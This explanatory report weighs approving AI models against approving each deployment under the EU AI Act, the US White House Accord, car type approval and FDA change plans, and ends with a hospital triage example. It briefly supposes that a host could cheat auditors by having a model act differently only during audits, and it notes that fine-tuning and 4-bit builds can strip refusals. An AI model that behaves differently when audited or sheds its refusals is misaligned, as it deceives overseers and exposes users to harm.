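Neither the EU nor the United States requires approval for each deployment of a model. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model must document it and, if it is powerful enough, assess its risks. A company that builds a high-risk product from the model must assess the product. Someone who compresses the weights or rewrites the system prompt rarely has to assess anything again. In the US, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but the published terms do not identify which deployments the auditors will examine.

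"Approval" is a loose term here, because no EU authority licenses a general-purpose model before its release. The developer tests the model and keeps records that the European Commission's AI Office can request. An "approved" model is therefore one that has passed the tests its developer or a government chose to run.

### EU duties for general-purpose models

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the EU's AI Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A system is the product people use, and can include a model, a system prompt, tools and filters, so a deployment is closer to a system than to a model.

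According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which normally means that its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, they must also evaluate it, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

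The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), define a model broadly. A model begins with its large pretraining run, and it legally remains the same model whatever the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. The guidelines list quantization among the techniques that would make a narrower definition hard to apply. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm guide, confirms that no amount of further training by the original developer creates a new model.

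One model in the legal sense can therefore include many checkpoints and builds. A developer could switch its own service from 16-bit to 4-bit weights without creating a new model. It would still have to keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess the risks.

Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment gives some support for counting everything from one pretraining run as one model, since models from the same run shared nearly all their weaknesses. But those models hardly differed in post-training, and other kinds of further training have changed refusals a great deal in what the Commission would still count as the same model.

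According to Freshfields, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot estimate the original computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

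Ordinary changes fall far below this threshold. Writing a system prompt and rounding the weights to 4 bits involve no training. Suppose the developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning takes about as much compute per token as pretraining, so another company would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If each of the 14,600 question-and-answer pairs in Fraser and colleagues' experiment had 300 tokens, five passes would come to 22 million tokens, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Training on this scale still severely weakened refusals.

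The threshold measures how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. The Commission set it high so that most companies could build on models without taking on a developer's duties. Even a company that crosses it has to document only its own modification. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the Commission promises to consider individual cases. A court could decide that removing a model's refusals significantly raises the model's systemic risk, even if the modification took little work.

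Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test models with tools and scaffolds like those in planned products. They also agree to look for dangerous abilities at least as skilfully as a likely attacker would, for example by fine-tuning the model. If further training or new tools materially change the risks, the companies agree to update their report to the AI Office.

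A developer can test its own service and the integrations it knows about, but not a 4-bit copy that a stranger makes a month after release. It can still estimate how much harm any copy could cause by removing the model's refusals and testing what the model can do without them.

### High-risk systems and substantial modification

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer to approving a deployment. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Before selling or using such a system, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this check itself.

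The provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change to a system already in use is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

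If another company makes a substantial change, it becomes the provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, applies the definition of a substantial change to software that screens job applicants. An employer might lower the score needed for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version. The software's purpose stays the same, but it may treat some applicants differently. Whether the change is substantial depends largely on what the vendor's first assessment anticipated, so a vendor can avoid later assessments by making the first one broad.

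CERRE proposes that the Commission publish a list of changes that can affect compliance, such as fine-tuning, distillation, altered filters, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. Its examples do not include quantization, but the legal definition covers any change that meets the two conditions.

The definition is hard to apply to compressed copies. A company that installs a 4-bit copy needs a new assessment only if the copy affects compliance, but it cannot know that without testing the copy. General quality scores are not enough to establish this, because compressed models can keep their quality while refusing fewer requests.

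In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modifications. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave it time by postponing the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the later date.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
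| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Most high-risk systems already on the market before the start date for their category are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus applied this exemption to whole types of system, so a vendor that sold one unit before the date could keep selling others of the same design under the exemption.

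### Outside auditors in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement known as the White House Accord. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
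2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection" are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

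It is unclear what the auditors will audit. The Accord refers to a company's controls, but the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and in December the White House spoke of monitoring "model safety". The difference matters because an auditor could conclude that a company's controls work well without sending a harmful request to any deployment. The Accord's wording is the best guide, since the companies signed it. None of the three descriptions mentions number formats, hosts or system prompts, though the January standards could be more specific.

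An audit of controls could still reveal problems that a model test would miss. For example, Anthropic's evaluations missed the serving faults of 2025, and an auditor who examined those evaluations might have found the gap. But the Accord does not cover most independent hosts. Amazon and Microsoft, which both serve other companies' models, are not among the six companies it covers.

Another US programme tests the models themselves. In May 2026 the government announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Evaluators can learn a lot about a checkpoint this way, but they can't test most of its eventual deployments because those don't exist yet.

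### The case for approving the model

The US pre-release testing programme and the EU's duties for developers both focus on assessing the model. The main argument for this is that all deployments of a checkpoint share its weights, which account for much of their behaviour. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the choice of model affected refusals far more than the choice of system prompt did. Most hosts score close to the reference deployment, and most 4-bit copies keep their refusals.

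Testing a model once and thoroughly is also efficient. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, time and sometimes access to a version without safeguards. A developer or government institute can arrange this, but a small company that uses the model for customer service cannot. The Commission likewise argues that heavy duties for every small modification would discourage companies from building on existing models.

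These arguments are strongest for tests of ability. A compressed copy rarely has more knowledge than the original, so a test that finds no dangerous knowledge in the original is good evidence about the copy too. Tests of refusals are weaker evidence about the copy, because a few 4-bit builds lose many of the original's refusals.

### The case for approving each deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, that nobody can judge safety from the model alone. A marketing email and a phishing email may contain the same text, and a model asked to write one cannot determine how the sender will use it. They wanted more defences outside the model rather than a licence for every deployment. But if safety depends on a model's surroundings, testers need to include them in the test.

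Kadadekar advises testing each compressed build's refusals directly. System prompts are an even stronger reason to test each deployment, because a strict prompt can make a model that refused nothing refuse most requests, so no single refusal rate describes the model.

Automated tests are cheap. An equivalence test with a margin of 2 points needs about 2,100 prompts, so a company with 60 combinations of build, engine and system prompt would need about 126,000 replies, plus those from the reference deployment. Larsen collected more than half that number for a single paper. Expert red-teaming is expensive, which is a good reason not to repeat it for every deployment, but its cost doesn't justify skipping the automated tests.

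Maintaining the approvals is harder. Hosts update their engines, customers edit their prompts and agents accumulate memories, so an approval could be out of date within weeks. A deployment as safe as the reference also has only an 80% chance of passing a test with 2,100 prompts, so about 12 of the 60 combinations would fail the first time even if all of them were that safe.

### The case for approving a range of configurations

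A regulator could instead approve a model for a stated range of configurations and require new tests for any others. The AI Act already works a little like this for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider described and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial modifications.

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Microsoft and other companies that would benefit from this policy supported or contributed to the project behind CERRE's paper. But CERRE also suggests a periodic check of whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, a safeguard that could inconvenience these companies.

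Comparing every version with the original reference deployment would catch a gradual decline that separate tests of each update can miss. Suppose a company accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate by no more than 2 points from the previous version. Ten updates that each lowered it by 1.5 points would all pass, but together they would lower it by 15 points. Applying the same limit to the total change from the original would catch the decline at the second update, when it reached 3 points.

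Defining the range is harder. "At least 4 bits per weight" would be too loose, because the behaviour of two 4-bit builds of one model can shift in opposite directions. The approval would need to list builds by their file hashes. For system prompts, the developer could fix the safety instructions and let customers fill in only certain fields, such as the company's name and opening hours. Temperature is easier, because a tester can try several values up to the highest one allowed. A range like this covers fewer deployments than a customer might expect, but each resembles one that a tester has run.

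A change within the range can still cause problems in the surrounding systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program scores each patient's surgical risk and others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarms after the operation. The scoring program's vendor recalibrates it, as the approved plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The other programs are unchanged and were designed around the old scores, so their alarms may now go off too late.

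### Vehicle type approval

Car regulators face a similar problem, because they cannot run every test on every car. In the EU, a national authority tests representative vehicles and approves the type. The manufacturer can then sell cars of that type, each with a certificate that it matches the approved design. The authority also checks *conformity of production* by inspecting the manufacturer's quality control and taking samples from production. If the manufacturer changes the design, the authority decides whether to require new tests.

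If language models were approved the way car types are, the checkpoint would be the type and each deployment would be a car. Checking that two files are identical is easier than checking that two cars are, because the customer can compare hashes. With attested hardware, a host could also prove which weights and engine it was running.

The comparison with cars does not hold when deployments of a model vary. Car makers may calculate official CO₂ figures by testing the members of a vehicle family with the highest and lowest energy demand and interpolating the figures for the rest. They can do this because engineers know how weight, air resistance and tyres affect fuel use. Kaya found no comparable measurement that predicts refusals, so testing 16-bit and 3-bit builds of a model would not show how a 4-bit build behaves.

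Users also alter language models far more than drivers alter their cars. Organizations that run open-weight models routinely write their own system prompts and use compressed copies. Conformity checks done before release would miss these changes.

Type approval failed seriously when Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. US regulators revealed this in 2015, and the EU later strengthened its checks on cars already on the market. A dishonest AI host could likewise cheat an auditor with software that recognizes audits and changes the model's behaviour only during them.

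### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices seek approval for future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for the device. Under guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, any retraining, the tests and the results an update must achieve before release.
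- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together.

After the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes in brain scans might let the manufacturer add support for a new brand of scanner if the software still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test images.

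This is close to approving a model for a range of configurations. A host could write a similar plan for a chat model, for example by committing to switch to a particular 8-bit build only if refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests stayed within 2 points of the reference.

The stroke software has one purpose, though, so the FDA and the manufacturer can agree on what counts as a good result. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks. CERRE points out that such models have no initial assessment of an intended purpose to compare a later change against.

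Change control plans also depend on the manufacturer controlling the updates. The developer of an open-weight model usually does not know who has compressed it or what system prompts they use. CERRE notes that the AI Act does not seem to require a company that modifies someone else's system to notify the original provider.

### A hospital with a 4-bit copy

Suppose a developer has tested the 16-bit version of its open-weight model thoroughly and met all its duties under the AI Act. A volunteer with no connection to the developer publishes a 4-bit copy. A hospital in the EU downloads the copy, writes its own system prompt and uses the model to suggest which emergency patients doctors should see first.

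The hospital is responsible for this tool because, under the AI Act, an organization that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if only its own staff use it. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital would need a conformity assessment from 2 December 2027. If the tool also counts as a medical device, the hospital would have to follow medical device rules too, and the later date of August 2028 may apply.

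The volunteer does not become the provider of a new model, because rounding the weights takes almost no computation. The developer remains responsible for the model it released, but it did not make the 4-bit copy or choose the system prompt. The developer may not have to give the hospital documentation either, because the AI Act exempts many free and open-source models without systemic risk from that duty.

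The hospital can reuse some of the developer's evidence.

| Evidence about the original model | Does it apply to the hospital's copy? |
|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Yes, because compression does not change the training data |
| Tests for dangerous knowledge | Mostly, because rounding rarely adds abilities |
| General benchmark scores | Roughly, but a short test should confirm them |
| Jailbreaks that worked | As a starting point for new tests |
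| Refusal rates | No, because both the build and the prompt can change them |
| Tests with the developer's safety filters | Only if the hospital installs the same filters |
| Monitoring of the developer's own service | No, because the hospital runs the model on its own servers |

None of this evidence shows that the model is good at triage. The hospital would have to test that itself, for example on past cases where doctors know which patients needed urgent care.

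The build and the system prompt should be tested together, because separate tests can underestimate their combined effect. In the earlier example, "Sorry" led "Sure" by two logits, and the model refused a harmful request 88% of the time. Suppose the 4-bit weights and the hospital's prompt each reduce this lead by one logit. Either change alone lowers the refusal rate to 73%, a loss of 15 points. Together, they make the two words equally likely and lower the refusal rate to 50%, a loss of 38 points. Adding the losses from separate tests would have suggested a loss of only 30 points.

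Too many refusals would also be dangerous in a hospital, where an emergency doctor may need to ask about a lethal dose of a drug or a patient's method of self-harm. The hospital should test its deployment with both legitimate medical questions and harmful requests, and compare the replies with those of the 16-bit original under the developer's recommended settings. If the refusal rates differ, testing the 4-bit copy without the hospital's prompt would help find the cause.

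If the hospital had bought a finished triage system, the vendor would be the provider and the hospital a deployer, even if the vendor had chosen the 4-bit weights. If the hospital later replaced the weights, and this was a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider. The vendor would then normally have to give the hospital the information and technical access it needed for a new assessment.

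If the hospital used the same 4-bit copy only to draft routine letters, the system would probably not be high-risk. The AI Act would then not require a conformity assessment, even though the weights would be the same.
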